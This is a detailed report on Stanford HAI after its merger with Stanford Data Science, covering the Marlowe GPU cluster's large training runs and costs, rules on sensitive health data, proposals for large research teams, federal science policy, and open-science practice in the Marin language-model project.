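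By 1 July the run had finished and the group was testing the model on benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026). Marlowe can evidently sustain a month-long job on most of its GPUs, which is an achievement for the staff. But HAI's updates had reported no benchmark scores by late November, so there is no public evidence yet of how good the model is.

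Kay Giesecke, in management science and engineering, had the second large reservation that HAI reported as complete. His group builds language models for finance and economics that learn from text in the order people wrote it. An ordinary model tested on predicting the markets of 2015 may have been trained on text about what happened in 2016, which would invalidate the test. In July the group used up to 192 GPUs for about 64 hours to choose settings for a larger training run.

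Jure Leskovec's group was due to use up to 192 GPUs from 8 to 15 September for models of DNA, RNA and proteins that could eventually simulate a living cell. HAI announced the schedule but hasn't posted a notice that the run finished. The group's model had 770 million parameters, and the group hopes to release versions with 3 billion to 15 billion.

A week like Leskovec's, with 192 GPUs running 24 hours a day, uses 32,256 GPU-hours and costs the group about $9,700 at $0.30 per GPU-hour. By the same calculation, the month for PSI-32B took 138,240 GPU-hours, worth about $34,600 at the price at the time. A professor could pay for either from a fairly ordinary research grant.

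The greater burden falls on other users. A run on 192 GPUs takes 77% of the machine and leaves 56 GPUs for all the other groups. For Giesecke's run, staff stopped jobs already running in the batch queue on Friday afternoon and let them resume on Monday morning, according to Stanford HAI's *Scaling Run Completed*. Users had two days' notice, and preempt jobs continued as usual. Groups pay extra for the batch queue to avoid interruption, but "non-preemptible" seems to mean only that ordinary jobs can't interrupt theirs, while staff still can.

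Large runs still account for a small share of Marlowe's use. The February test, PSI-32B and Giesecke's run together took at most 155,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 3 million that Marlowe had delivered by the end of August. Other groups, such as Tolias's, which has trained models on 128 GPUs, have used more than half the cluster without a special reservation. But the three runs are the closest so far to the large, long projects that are the best argument for the merger, and Marlowe could not host many more of them without turning away the 200 groups that use it for smaller work.

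### Who really pays

Users' fees cover very little of Marlowe's cost. If researchers used all 248 GPUs for every hour of a year, they would pay about $650,000 for 2.17 million GPU-hours at $0.30 each. Actual income must be lower, because the machine isn't always full, interruptible jobs cost less, and new groups pay nothing at first.

Stanford hasn't said how long the $30 million commitment has to last. If it had to last five years, Marlowe would cost $6 million a year, or about $2.76 for each GPU-hour it could deliver, and users would pay at most about a ninth of that. Over ten years, they would still pay less than a quarter of the cost.

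This seems a sensible way to run a university cluster. A price near the full cost would put Marlowe out of reach for groups without large grants, while free access would encourage waste. But fees at this level can't pay for a replacement. September's price rise brings in at most about $109,000 more a year. The money for any new cluster will have to come from the university's budget or from donors, so Hennessy's promise to help find resources matters more than the price list.

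### Marlowe beside other clusters

Stanford's older shared cluster, Sherlock, has nearly five times as many GPUs as Marlowe. Stanford Research Computing's *Sherlock facts* (2026) lists 1,176 GPUs, 8,718 user accounts and 1,280 research groups. Sherlock is also free, but its GPUs are of 14 models from five generations, and professors who have bought nodes get priority on them. Anyone else can use the shared nodes. By July 2026 owners had about 87% of the CPU cores, according to Stanford Research Computing's *Sherlock*, which doesn't give the split for GPUs.

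Sherlock can run thousands of small and medium tasks at once, while Marlowe has the identical chips and fast links that work best for training a single large model. NVIDIA's *Stanford’s DGX SuperPOD Marlowe Helps Researchers Scale AI and Data-Driven Discovery* puts Stanford's total computing at more than 18 million GPU-hours a year, of which Marlowe could supply at most 12%. NVIDIA makes the chips and uses the article as advertising, but it has no obvious reason to understate Marlowe's share. HAI therefore controls Stanford's best shared machine for large AI models, but only a modest fraction of the university's GPU time.

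Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has a much larger cluster than Marlowe. Its 1,144 GPUs include 384 H100s and 424 H200s, a newer version of the chip with more memory. Those two types alone give it more than three times as many high-end GPUs as Marlowe. Harvard may soon roughly double that capacity, The Harvard Crimson reported in October in *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Kempner co-director Bernardo Sabatini and an anonymous source gave the $25 million figure, which Harvard had not finalized.

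Kempner's standard rules, however, limit one user to 16 GPUs at a time and one account to 96. Sabatini said that problems needing many GPUs for months had been largely absent from universities and "definitely absent from Harvard". By that standard, it was unusual for Stanford to give one team 192 GPUs for a month. Stanford has a smaller cluster but has been more willing to let one team use most of it.

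Carnegie Mellon's cluster is closer in size to Marlowe. CMU's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 296 H100s in 37 nodes, which the university rents from Google's cloud service. Renting saves a university from housing and repairing the machine, but owning one is usually cheaper if researchers keep it busy for years. They have kept Marlowe fairly busy, with utilization of 74% or more.

AI companies use much larger clusters. Imbue, a startup that was never among the largest AI companies, has described preparing a cluster of 4,088 H100s for experiments with language models, more than 16 times the size of Marlowe. The leading companies now have far bigger clusters of newer chips.

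A calculation shows what the difference means in practice. Training the open language model Marin 535B takes about 2.7×10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At the 45% efficiency that Yamins's group achieved, all 248 GPUs together would manage about 1.1×10¹⁷ operations a second:

248 × 989×10¹² × 0.45 ≈ 1.1×10¹⁷

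At that rate, 2.7×10²⁴ operations would take about 24.5 million seconds, or roughly 280 days. The run would occupy all of Marlowe for those nine months and need ten consecutive reservations at the 30-day limit. Imbue's cluster could finish the same work in about 17 days at the same efficiency. The month given to PSI-32B would have provided about a twelfth of the operations.

Stanford was partly right when it said in 2024 that Marlowe would let faculty do what only industry had been able to do. A professor can use Marlowe to train a model with tens of billions of parameters, which few universities can offer, but training a model the size of Marin 535B on it would take too long to be practical.

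Seven months after the merger, Stanford doesn't appear to have announced a successor to Marlowe. HAI has set Marlowe's prices through August 2027, so it presumably expects to run the machine at least until then. Professors can buy nodes with eight H200s for Sherlock, another Stanford cluster. Stanford Research Computing's *Introducing SH4_G8TF64.1, now with 8x H200 GPUs* cites tests in which the H200 ran a large language model 28% to 45% faster than the H100, the chip Marlowe uses. A professor with enough grant money can therefore own better chips than Marlowe has, though only a few of them. The argument that one institute should plan the next cluster is still sound, but there is no public plan to judge it by.

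### Where sensitive data has to go

Landay's first example of a problem that called for the merger was healthcare delivery, which depends on sensitive data. Marlowe provides the computing power, but Stanford doesn't allow patients' health records on it.

The rule is based on the three levels of data risk defined in Stanford University IT's *Risk Classifications*. Low-risk data is public or would do no harm if it leaked. Moderate-risk data isn't public, or its loss could do mild harm. Data is high-risk if the law requires Stanford to protect it, if Stanford would have to notify the government or the people concerned after a leak, or if a leak could do serious harm. Health information, Social Security numbers and passport numbers are all high-risk, and a mixed dataset takes the level of its riskiest part.

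Stanford has approved Marlowe only for low- and moderate-risk data, and not for the National Institutes of Health's controlled-access datasets, which include some important collections of human genetic data. Sherlock has the same limits. These limits don't affect most research, since most of Stanford's research data is low-risk.

The rule affects Landay's three examples differently. Data on the formation of the cosmos can go on Marlowe, but raw patient records can't. Education is less clear. Stanford classes student records as moderate-risk, which would seem to allow them, but its instructions for Marlowe also forbid personally identifying information. A researcher would apparently have to remove students' identities first, and a school district could set stricter terms.

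Researchers can partly work around this rule. Sherri Rose, a statistician who studies health policy, planned to use Marlowe to develop methods on simulated and synthetic data, which describe no real patient. Curtis Langlotz's group is using Stanford's 2 petabytes of radiology data to build a model that interprets medical images. HAI lists the project among Marlowe's users but doesn't explain how its data meets the rule. Presumably the group removes patients' identities before using the cluster, or does part of the work elsewhere. Removing identities works reasonably well for chest X-rays but is harder for doctors' notes, where a name or an unusual family history can appear anywhere.

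Researchers who need the original records have two main options, neither of which belongs to HAI. One is Carina, a cluster on Stanford's premises that Stanford Research Computing reserves for high-risk data. A Stanford professor must lead the project, and the university's security and privacy offices must assess each new dataset. According to Stanford Research Computing's *Migrate to Carina 2.0*, projects that use only the medical school's research data repository or the Population Health Sciences collection can skip the assessment because the university has already assessed both.

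Carina is free but small. It has 40 Nvidia L40S GPUs, eight on each of five nodes, with 48 gigabytes of memory per GPU, according to Stanford Research Computing's *GPUs on Carina*. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 384 gigabytes of GPU memory on one node is enough to train a model of at most 24 billion parameters, and in practice a much smaller one. Adapting an existing model can take much less memory, so Carina is still useful for AI. But its longest queue limits jobs to five days, compared with 30 on Marlowe.

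The current Carina cluster opened in January 2026. It replaces an older cluster that has more GPUs, though most of them are older. Stanford Research Computing's *Carina Resources* lists 88 GPUs in the old cluster, including eight H100s. Stanford plans to close the old cluster on 31 December 2026, according to Stanford Population Health Sciences' *Option 2*.

The other option is Nero, which runs on Google's cloud and suits projects that need a lot of computing for a short time. Stanford University IT has approved it for health data, but not for making decisions about patients in real time. Nero can grow much larger than Carina if the professor can afford it. Stanford negotiates a discount with Google and passes the bill on to the research group, so Nero has no equivalent of Marlowe's 30-cent price.

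A team that wants to train a large model on patients' records at Stanford must therefore fit it onto 40 GPUs or pay for cloud computing. The merger hasn't changed this, because SDS had no secure cluster to contribute. Harvard Medical School also keeps a separate, more secure cluster for medical data. To do the healthcare research that Landay described, HAI will need either a secure section in Marlowe's successor or a budget for cloud computing, and it has announced neither.

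## Large research teams, centers and fellowships

Landay wants HAI to supply people as well as computing time. In the May interview he called for "team science at scale", meaning groups of 20 to 30 instead of the traditional lab of about five. Professors, postdocs and graduate students would work alongside research engineers, data scientists, designers and program managers.

### What the added staff do, and who would pay them

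In a small university lab, students do nearly all the work, including writing the software, cleaning the data and running the experiments, and they move on soon after the paper comes out. This trains scientists well and produces good prototypes, but it seldom produces anything other people can rely on.

A research engineer rewrites the prototype so that it can run for weeks on hundreds of chips, recover when one fails and still work after the student graduates. A data scientist prepares the data and checks that it can support the conclusions, for example by making sure the training data contains no test questions. Designers watch the intended users, such as nurses or teachers, at work and test early versions with them. Landay wants researchers to consider users from the start of a project, but in most labs nobody has the training or time to do this. A program manager handles the schedule,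 budget and agreements with hospitals or companies, which otherwise fall to the professor.

HAI already employs a few such people, but Marlowe's research data scientists serve 200 groups. Landay's would belong to a single project.

Ordinary grants don't stretch that far. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health pays about $250,000 a year for a project that the applicant specifies in advance, according to *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report to the president by Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A brochure for donors gives a rough idea of how many people that buys. Stanford Data Science asked for $1.5 million to support 26 doctoral students for a year. Its fellowship covers half of each student's costs, so one student apparently costs about $115,000 a year. If everyone on a team of 25 cost only that much, the team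 would need $2.9 million a year, and the standard grant would pay for two of its members. (Engineers cost more than students, while departments already pay most professors, so the true figure could be higher or lower.)

Academic careers are as much an obstacle as grants. Kratsios argues that universities reward individual credit and published papers, so researchers neglect datasets, shared code and other work that helps everyone. An engineer who spends three years making a colleague's software reliable may have little to show a promotion committee. Students and postdocs leave every few years and take their knowledge with them.

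Companies also pay far more. In Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the institute's leaders cited reports that Meta had offered top AI researchers packages of $100 million or more. They concluded that universities lacked the computing, the data and the right balance of researchers and software engineers to train people for work on large models. A bigger team could improve that balance but wouldn't close the gap in pay.

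### The request to the White House

In November 2025 Kratsios's office asked the public how the government could strengthen American science. Eight scholars from HAI and SDS answered on 26 December with Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025). The signatories were Rishi Bommasani, John Etchemendy, Surya Ganguli, Daniel Ho, Guido Imbens, James Landay, Fei-Fei Li and Russell Wald. They include all three leaders of the merger's transition team, so the response is probably the best early statement of what those leaders wanted the merged institute to do.

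The eight scholars began with the imbalance between companies and universities. Private investment in American AI reached $150.8 billion in 2024, and industry produced 90% of that year's most notable models, up from 60% a year earlier. They feared that AI researchers would increasingly choose questions for their commercial value, and that companies would avoid risky work with no obvious product. They argued that universities reward curiosity and can take those risks. Deep learning and ImageNet, the labeled image collection that Li helped create, came from academic labs.

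But they also thought that universities had to change. AI moves quickly, and its most advanced research needs more money and equipment than one professor can gather. They therefore asked the government to support teams of software engineers, computer scientists and specialists in other fields who would work together and share data and computing.

Universities, companies and government would run these efforts through a consortium, with dedicated laboratories modeled partly on national laboratories such as SLAC. The members would share data, computing, professional staff and specially built open models. The scholars wanted Congress to codify and fully fund the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time and data, but considered this only a first step. They said large teams would persuade more AI researchers to stay in universities, where they could train the next generation.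 They also recommended that the government support open-source research.

The case for more resources is strong, but the case for large teams is weaker because the scholars gave little evidence that such teams do better research. The full text of Stanford HAI (2025) cites one review of research on scientific collaboration, by Hall and colleagues, when it introduces the term "team science", but reports none of the review's results. One of the scholars' own examples of academic success even weakens the case for large teams, because it was the work of three people. They credited a 1986 paper on backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, with reviving deep learning.

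If commercial value has too much influence on AI research, the consortium could also bring that influence into universities by giving companies a share in running the new laboratories. Rules on who chooses the projects would help, but the scholars didn't address the problem.

### What the government did

According to *Science Community Weighs in on Federal Plans to Accelerate US Innovation* (McKenzie, 2026), the White House received more than 12,000 comments but had not published them by late January 2026, when its science office did not answer a reporter's question about next steps. Kratsios's report of 21 July is the closest thing to a federal reply.

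Kratsios agrees with much of the Stanford diagnosis. He describes a gap between grants to single professors and billion-dollar projects such as particle colliders. Projects in that gap need tens of millions of dollars, about five years and coordinated teams of ten to a hundred people, a range that includes Landay's. He also wants stable, well-paid careers for staff scientists, engineers and technicians.

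Kratsios disagrees about where these teams should work. In a table comparing research institutions, he rates universities as well suited to curiosity-driven research and training but poorly suited to large engineering projects and long-term tool development. He prefers new organizations, including nonprofits that hire professionals to solve one problem, then shut down.

Kratsios's main example is more favorable to universities than his table is, because it suggests that a university can house large-scale research if someone funds it. Three people won the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on proteins. Two were from a corporate laboratory, and the third was an academic. Kratsios says the academic's research began with federal money, later drew heavy private support and grew into a large center affiliated with a university.

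Federal funding is following Kratsios's preference. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is putting $1.5 billion over a decade into independent research teams through a program called X-Labs (Buntz, 2026, *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'*). NSF describes these as full-time teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs who control their own operations. After a preparatory phase, a team can receive up to $50 million a year, more than the original HAI's total spending in fiscal 2025.

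The NSF is now funding something close to what the eight HAI scholars described, but its solicitation specifies "institutionally independent" organizations. A team inside HAI almost certainly wouldn't qualify, though its members could leave Stanford or set up a separate nonprofit.

Universities may still benefit from the budget memorandum attached to Kratsios's report. It directs agencies to consider other ways of supporting teams of ten to a hundred people and to propose more grants that last at least five years, with all the money committed in the first year. Agencies had 90 days, until October, to submit plans, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). But new kinds of grants may not make up for cuts elsewhere. When NSF announced X-Labs in May, the agency's core budget faced a proposed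 cut of 55%, Buntz reported. Outside sponsors supply less than 4% of HAI's own income, but its professors' laboratories depend on such grants.

### The centers HAI inherited

The merged institute already has groups that span departments. Stanford HAI's *Centers & Labs* lists eleven, six of which come from SDS. The table shows the main ones.

| Center | Origin | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Research on Foundation Models | HAI | Studying and building large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks |
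| Digital Economy Lab | HAI | AI's effects on work and the economy |
| Causal Science Center | SDS | Methods for telling cause from correlation |
| Center for Sustainability Data Science | SDS | Bringing data scientists and environmental researchers together |
| Center for Decoding the Universe | SDS and the Kavli astrophysics institute | Methods for very large astronomical datasets |
| Center for Open and Reproducible Science (CORES) | SDS | Training in research that others can check and repeat |
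| Center for Health Data Science | SDS | Medical and health research |
| Center for Neural Data Science | SDS | Neuroscience |

The other three are the Stanford AI Lab, a center for designing markets with computers, and a lab that studies AI in organizations. In its merger announcement, Stanford also credits HAI with a center on the science of intelligence and another on aging in place, which develops sensors and software to help older people stay in their homes. Neither is on the list, and HAI may now count them as partners.

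Most of the SDS centers are networks rather than laboratories. A professor leads each one, and members from different departments meet, teach each other methods and sometimes start projects together. According to Stanford Data Science's *Director's Report* for 2022–23, the Causal Science Center ran a weekly online seminar and a conference at which 16 graduate students spoke. The sustainability center started with seminars on wildfires. CORES taught researchers to use programming tools and gave awards for open science, and the university agreed to pay for a director of open scholarship there.

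A network like this is useful and fairly cheap, but it isn't a team of 25 people working on one problem. It might help such a team form, because an astronomer who has never met a statistician is unlikely to hire one.

### From telescope images to an expansion rate

SDS and the Kavli Institute for Particle Astrophysics and Cosmology opened the Center for Decoding the Universe in October 2024, with the physicists Susan Clark and Risa Wechsler as co-directors. Clark said the center was needed because new astronomical data is arriving too fast and in too great a volume for many traditional techniques.

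Sydney Erikson, a doctoral student in physics who studies gravitational lenses, was one of the researchers SDS associated with the center. A massive galaxy bends light from an object far behind it, so a telescope can record several images of the same object. The light in each image takes a different path, so if the object flickers, the images flicker at different times, often days or weeks apart. A faster expansion of the universe means a shorter delay, but to calculate the expansion rate, astronomers also need to know how much mass the galaxy has and where that mass lies.

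Estimating the mass of each lens with conventional methods is slow. Astronomers can instead simulate thousands of lenses whose masses they know, train a neural network to estimate the masses from the simulated images, and apply the network to real images. Combining the delays and mass estimates from many lenses gives an expansion rate and a margin of error. The network's estimates can be wrong if real galaxies differ from the simulated ones, and the errors may all be in the same direction, so that adding more lenses doesn't cancel them. Statisticians have long studied this kind of problem, which is a good reason to have them in the same center as astronomers.

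The center's own results are harder to identify. It was only months old when Stanford Data Science (SDS) described Erikson's research, and SDS could report a forum that brought physicists together with computer scientists, electrical engineers and bioengineers. SDS also hoped that methods for spotting unusual objects in the sky would be useful in financial services. Both are plausible first steps, but neither is a scientific finding that depended on the center.

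### Shared professors and independent students

SDS also recruited professors jointly with departments. One search in 2021 ended without a hire. Through later searches, it hired Laura Gwilliams with psychology and the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, Brian Hie with chemical engineering, Brian Trippe with statistics and Ludwig Schmidt with computer science. All four teach in the undergraduate data science major.

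A joint appointment gives the institute a lasting tie to a department, but the professor must satisfy colleagues in both. Schmidt had held research roles at Anthropic, according to Stanford Data Science's *Meet New SDS Faculty Ludwig Schmidt*, so his appointment suggests that SDS could compete for people with industry experience. Hie works on Evo, an AI model for biology, and holds a post at the Arc Institute, an independent research organization of roughly the kind that Kratsios favors.

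The Data Science Scholars program pays half of a doctoral student's fellowship costs for two years. SDS admitted 13 or 14 students each fall, so about 26 to 31 held the fellowship at any one time. SDS's figure of 30 a year presumably includes students in their second year. The scholars meet weekly to share methods and discuss their work. Students from every school can apply, but of the 53 scholars SDS counted for 2020–22, 17 came from engineering, 17 from humanities and sciences, and one each from law and business. SDS also supported a few postdocs, usually for two years, and in fall 2022 it had more than 70 applications for three places. HAI brought its own graduate fellowship program to the merger.

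These fellowships serve a different purpose from Landay's teams. A student with outside money depends less on a professor's grant and can follow her own idea, whereas a large project needs people to do scheduled tasks. HAI's leaders argue that students should join larger teams to learn to build large models. This is reasonable for some students, but if HAI used the fellowships to staff big projects, students would lose some of that freedom.

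It is hard to tell how much centers and fellowships improve research. *Superstars in the making?* (Biancani and colleagues, 2018) studied interdisciplinary centers at Stanford. A center may make its members more productive, or it may attract people who were already productive. SDS chose 13 scholars a year from more than 100 applicants, so their later success is weak evidence that the program helped them. A better test would compare scholars with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and HAI presumably has the records to do it.

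### Do larger teams do better research?

The best-known study of team size is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), in which Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each work by how later researchers cited it. For a paper, let *a* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The score is then:

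D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

A score near 1 suggests that the paper replaced the work it built on, because later researchers stopped citing its references. A score near −1 suggests that it developed an existing line of research. If 50 later papers cite only the paper, 30 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the paper scores 0.2.

Disruption scores fell as teams grew from one person to 50, by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Wu, Wang and Evans argued that science also needs large teams, to develop the new ideas that small teams introduce. By this account, a team of 25 would be better suited to turning a promising medical model into something hospitals can use than to finding the next backpropagation.

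One of the SDS scholars' most admired results also came from a small team. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for showing that apparently sudden jumps in language models' abilities can disappear when researchers measure performance differently.

However, the disruption score has a serious flaw because reference lists have grown longer over the decades. When a paper has more references, later authors who cite it are more likely to cite one of its references too, which raises *b* and lowers the score even if the paper is just as original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli took account of this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025). They found that team size had only a small effect, and that the relationship turned positive for teams of eight or more authors. Landay's teams would be well above that size, so the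 2019 study is not a good reason to reject them.

Both studies also measure team size by counting authors, but engineers and program managers often don't appear on papers, and a group of 25 might publish ten papers with four authors each. Teams were not randomly assigned to problems, so large teams may score differently because they take on different work.

How a team divides its work may matter as much as its size. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022), Xu, Wu and Evans used almost 90,000 researchers' reports of their own work on a paper to estimate what share of each team played a leading role. They then extended the estimate to more than 16 million papers. Teams with few leaders produced less novel work than teams of the same size with many, even when the same person belonged to both. Research by one professor directing two dozen assistants would therefore probably be less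 original than research by a team of the same size that several professors lead together.

Distance between team members also seems to matter. Lin, Frey and Wu compared 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023) and found that scattered teams were less likely than local ones to make breakthroughs. In October 2025, HAI's leaders proposed research centers on several continents that would share staff, data and leadership. Sharing data over such distances is sensible, but splitting one team among the centers could make its work somewhat less original.

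Some of what Landay hopes to get from large teams might come from longer funding instead. Kratsios cites a comparison in which scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists on federal grants. The institute now gives each scientist roughly $10 million over seven years with few conditions. Because it funds individuals, the result supports long, flexible funding more clearly than it supports large teams.

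AI may also change how many people a project needs. In early 2024, mathematicians began translating a proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are, into a form a computer can check. After 18 months, more than 20 people had made progress but were stuck on the hardest parts, Kratsios reports. A startup using AI then finished the job in three weeks. Much of a research engineer's work is also writing and checking code, so a team that needed ten engineers in 2024 may need far fewer now. The work of collecting data, negotiating with hospitals and testing designs with users will probably shrink more slowly. The large studies of team size mostly cover research from before AI could do much of this work, so they don't show how large a team should be in 2026.

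None of these studies compares a 25-person university team with five ordinary labs that receive the same money. Without such a comparison, the best argument for Landay's teams is that some projects need several kinds of professional for years, and five separate labs would have trouble hiring them.

### Teams funded since the merger

HAI doesn't appear to have announced a team of 20 to 30 people in the seven months since the merger. The nearest equivalents are the teams funded by its Hoffman-Yee grants. In November 2026, seven teams in medicine, science, law and education won a total of $3.5 million, according to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*.

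Each Hoffman-Yee team can receive up to $500,000 in the first year and compete for up to $2 million more over the next two years, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*. Five teams from the 2024 round won this second stage of funding. By then the program had distributed $27.6 million, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Research Teams Receive New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding for 2025*.

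HAI's other awards are usually much smaller. Stanford HAI's *Grant Programs* counts 600 projects and just over $60 million, or about $100,000 per project. (It also counts 415 professors who have received grants, which may be the source of the "network of more than 400 scholars" in Stanford's merger announcement.)

Other parts of Stanford are also starting large projects. In November, the university launched one to build predictive models of the brain and speed up the detection and treatment of brain disorders (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*). Brain modeling would suit a large team, but the project is too new to show whether large teams work better.

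If each person costs as much as a doctoral student, the first year of a Hoffman-Yee award pays for about four people, close to the size of the traditional lab that Landay wants to move beyond. The teams may be larger, because they can include professors whom departments already pay and students with fellowships. But at the same cost per person, the $3.5 million that HAI divided among seven teams would have supported one team of 25 for about 14 months.

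## Open science, code, data and models

Landay wants HAI's researchers to share nearly everything they produce. In its merger announcement, Stanford HAI said openness would be its "defining commitment" and listed open science, open-source code, open datasets and open education. Landay added open models to that list in an interview with Stanford HAI the same day. A trained model is often the most expensive thing an AI project makes, and people argue more about releasing models than about releasing anything else the project produces.

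Landay justified the commitment by arguing that nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe or harmful without knowing what is in it, and that openness separates universities from the companies that dominate AI. The first claim is a little too strong, because outsiders can learn a lot by testing a closed model. But they can't tell whether it passed an exam by reasoning or because its training data contained the answers.

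Stanford's historical examples of open science are ImageNet and FlashAttention. ImageNet gave researchers a shared test of image recognition. FlashAttention is free software that speeds up language models by moving less data in and out of a chip's slower memory, and it saved other groups from writing the same difficult code. Both support the case for openness, though ImageNet is a decade older than HAI.

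In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) makes the case more generally, drawing on an essay by the statistician David Donoho. Donoho credits much of AI's progress to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers work on the same datasets, compete on the same tests and publish their code, so that everyone can start from the best result so far. Recht traces the practice to work at Bell Labs in the 1960s on reading handwritten digits, and argues that the field abandoned it when large language models arrived.

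### What each kind of release allows

"Open" can mean several things, and each lets an outsider check something different.

| Release | What an outsider can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Follow the argument and look for flaws in the method | Whether the code did what the paper describes |
| Code | Find programming mistakes and try the method on other data | Whether the original data supports the result |
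| Data | Repeat the analysis and look for errors, bias or leaked test questions | How the team chose and cleaned the data |
| Weights (a model's trained parameters) | Run, test, modify and study the model | Why the model turned out as it did |
| Training records | See what the team tried, changed and abandoned | Whether a second run would give the same result |
| Courses | Learn to do similar work | Whether any particular result is right |

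People often confuse open weights with open source. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Meta's Llama and the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi have only open weights. The smaller group of fully open models includes OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Marin, a project that began at Stanford.

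Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. Mozilla also estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Because there are already plenty of good models to download, a university can contribute more by releasing the data and training records that companies keep private.

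### Marin's public record

Marin is Stanford's clearest example of open science. The engineer David Hall and the computer scientist Percy Liang started it in 2024 at HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab" because it shares the data, experiments, settings and training logs along with the finished model.

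Marin's team records each experiment as a public "issue" on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Before a big run, the team also publishes a forecast of the result. Anyone can then follow the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, during training. The team keeps failed experiments on record too. Nobody can quietly change a public forecast, and the public record makes disappointing experiments harder to bury. Medical researchers register trials in advance for similar reasons.

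Marin is open about where it improvised. In its account of an early model with 8 billion parameters, it says that the schedule for how much text the model processed at each step wasn't part of the original plan. Hall writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the team more or less guessed the settings for the next model, which had 32 billion parameters, and trained it on chips that the provider could take back at any time.

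During the Marin 32B training run, the loss kept jumping, far more often than it had with the smaller model. According to Marin, people watching the public curves wrote in with advice, and some told the team the run was doomed. On most days just one person kept it going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The team eventually changed the model's design during training, moved it to more stable hardware and finished the run.

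Such records can save other teams time because they include failures that researchers seldom put in papers but that others could easily run into. While preparing for its largest run, the Marin team found an arithmetic error. In roughly one run in ten, it made part of the model collapse on about one step in 10,000. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) links to the public discussion of the error and its fix. In another test, the largest spikes in the corrections to one part of the model were about six times the typical size. Raising that part's learning rate (the size of each correction) by 20% increased this to about 60 times, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700 times.

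### How small models predict a large one

Marin's forecasts rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as training computation increases. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on less text.

Researchers first train models of several sizes on the same small budget. The smallest can't learn enough from the text, the largest see too little of it, and one in between has the lowest loss. They repeat this at several budgets, fit a curve through the best results and extend it to the budget of the large run. The curve usually has this form:

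L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss and C is the number of operations. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing the team used, while A and α describe how quickly the rest shrinks as C grows. The team gets the values of E, A and α from the small runs.

The team tested this method on a set of models called Delphi, trained using 3×10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the model's public description, the method predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2% from runs 300 times smaller. Predicting scores on exams or programming tests takes a second calculation, which adds another source of error.

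Small runs also replaced the guesswork that had troubled the 32-billion-parameter model. Dial gives a formula, fitted to earlier experiments, for one of the main learning rates:

learning rate = 0.0876 × T^−0.346 × h^−0.345 × √B

T is the total number of training tokens, h is the model's width and B is the number of tokens per step. Under this formula, doubling T lowers the learning rate by about 21%. The formula gives a learning rate of roughly 0.00076 for Marin's largest model.

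Other universities can check much of this work. At the 45% efficiency that Yamins's group reached on Marlowe, one H100 could repeat the smallest Delphi run in about two hours, and all of Marlowe could repeat the largest in ten or eleven days. Repeating the training of Marin's newest model would take Marlowe about nine months, so most outsiders will have to rely on the records to check it.

### The 535-billion-parameter run

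That model, Marin 535B-A23B, has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", in which most of each layer consists of 384 small networks. The model selects eight of these for each token, and two additional networks process every token.

The team trained it on 18 trillion tokens, in about 390,000 steps of 46.1 million tokens each. Counting six operations per active parameter per token gives an estimate of 2.5×10²⁴ operations. The full total is about 2.7×10²⁴, probably mostly because the estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. The team had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips, enough to fill ten 72-chip NVL72 systems and most of an eleventh.

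Pretraining, the first stage of training, began in August 2026. The team expected to finish it on 1 December but finished on 5 November, which appears to be the latest milestone it has announced. The model still needs post-training, which turns a system that continues a text into one that follows instructions.

The forecast is a weaker test for this model than it was for Delphi. The team predicted a score on Paloma, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, from runs 300 times smaller. But it planned to keep improving the model during training, and Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the prediction as a lower bound. The team did change the training data mix partway through. A score better than the forecast would therefore be weak evidence about the scaling law, though a worse one would be a clear failure. In early September,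 about two weeks after the run started, Hall reported that it was matching its predictions.

The computing came from outside Stanford. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated it, and the chips were in data centers run by the cloud company CoreWeave. Google had donated the computing for Marin's earlier models.

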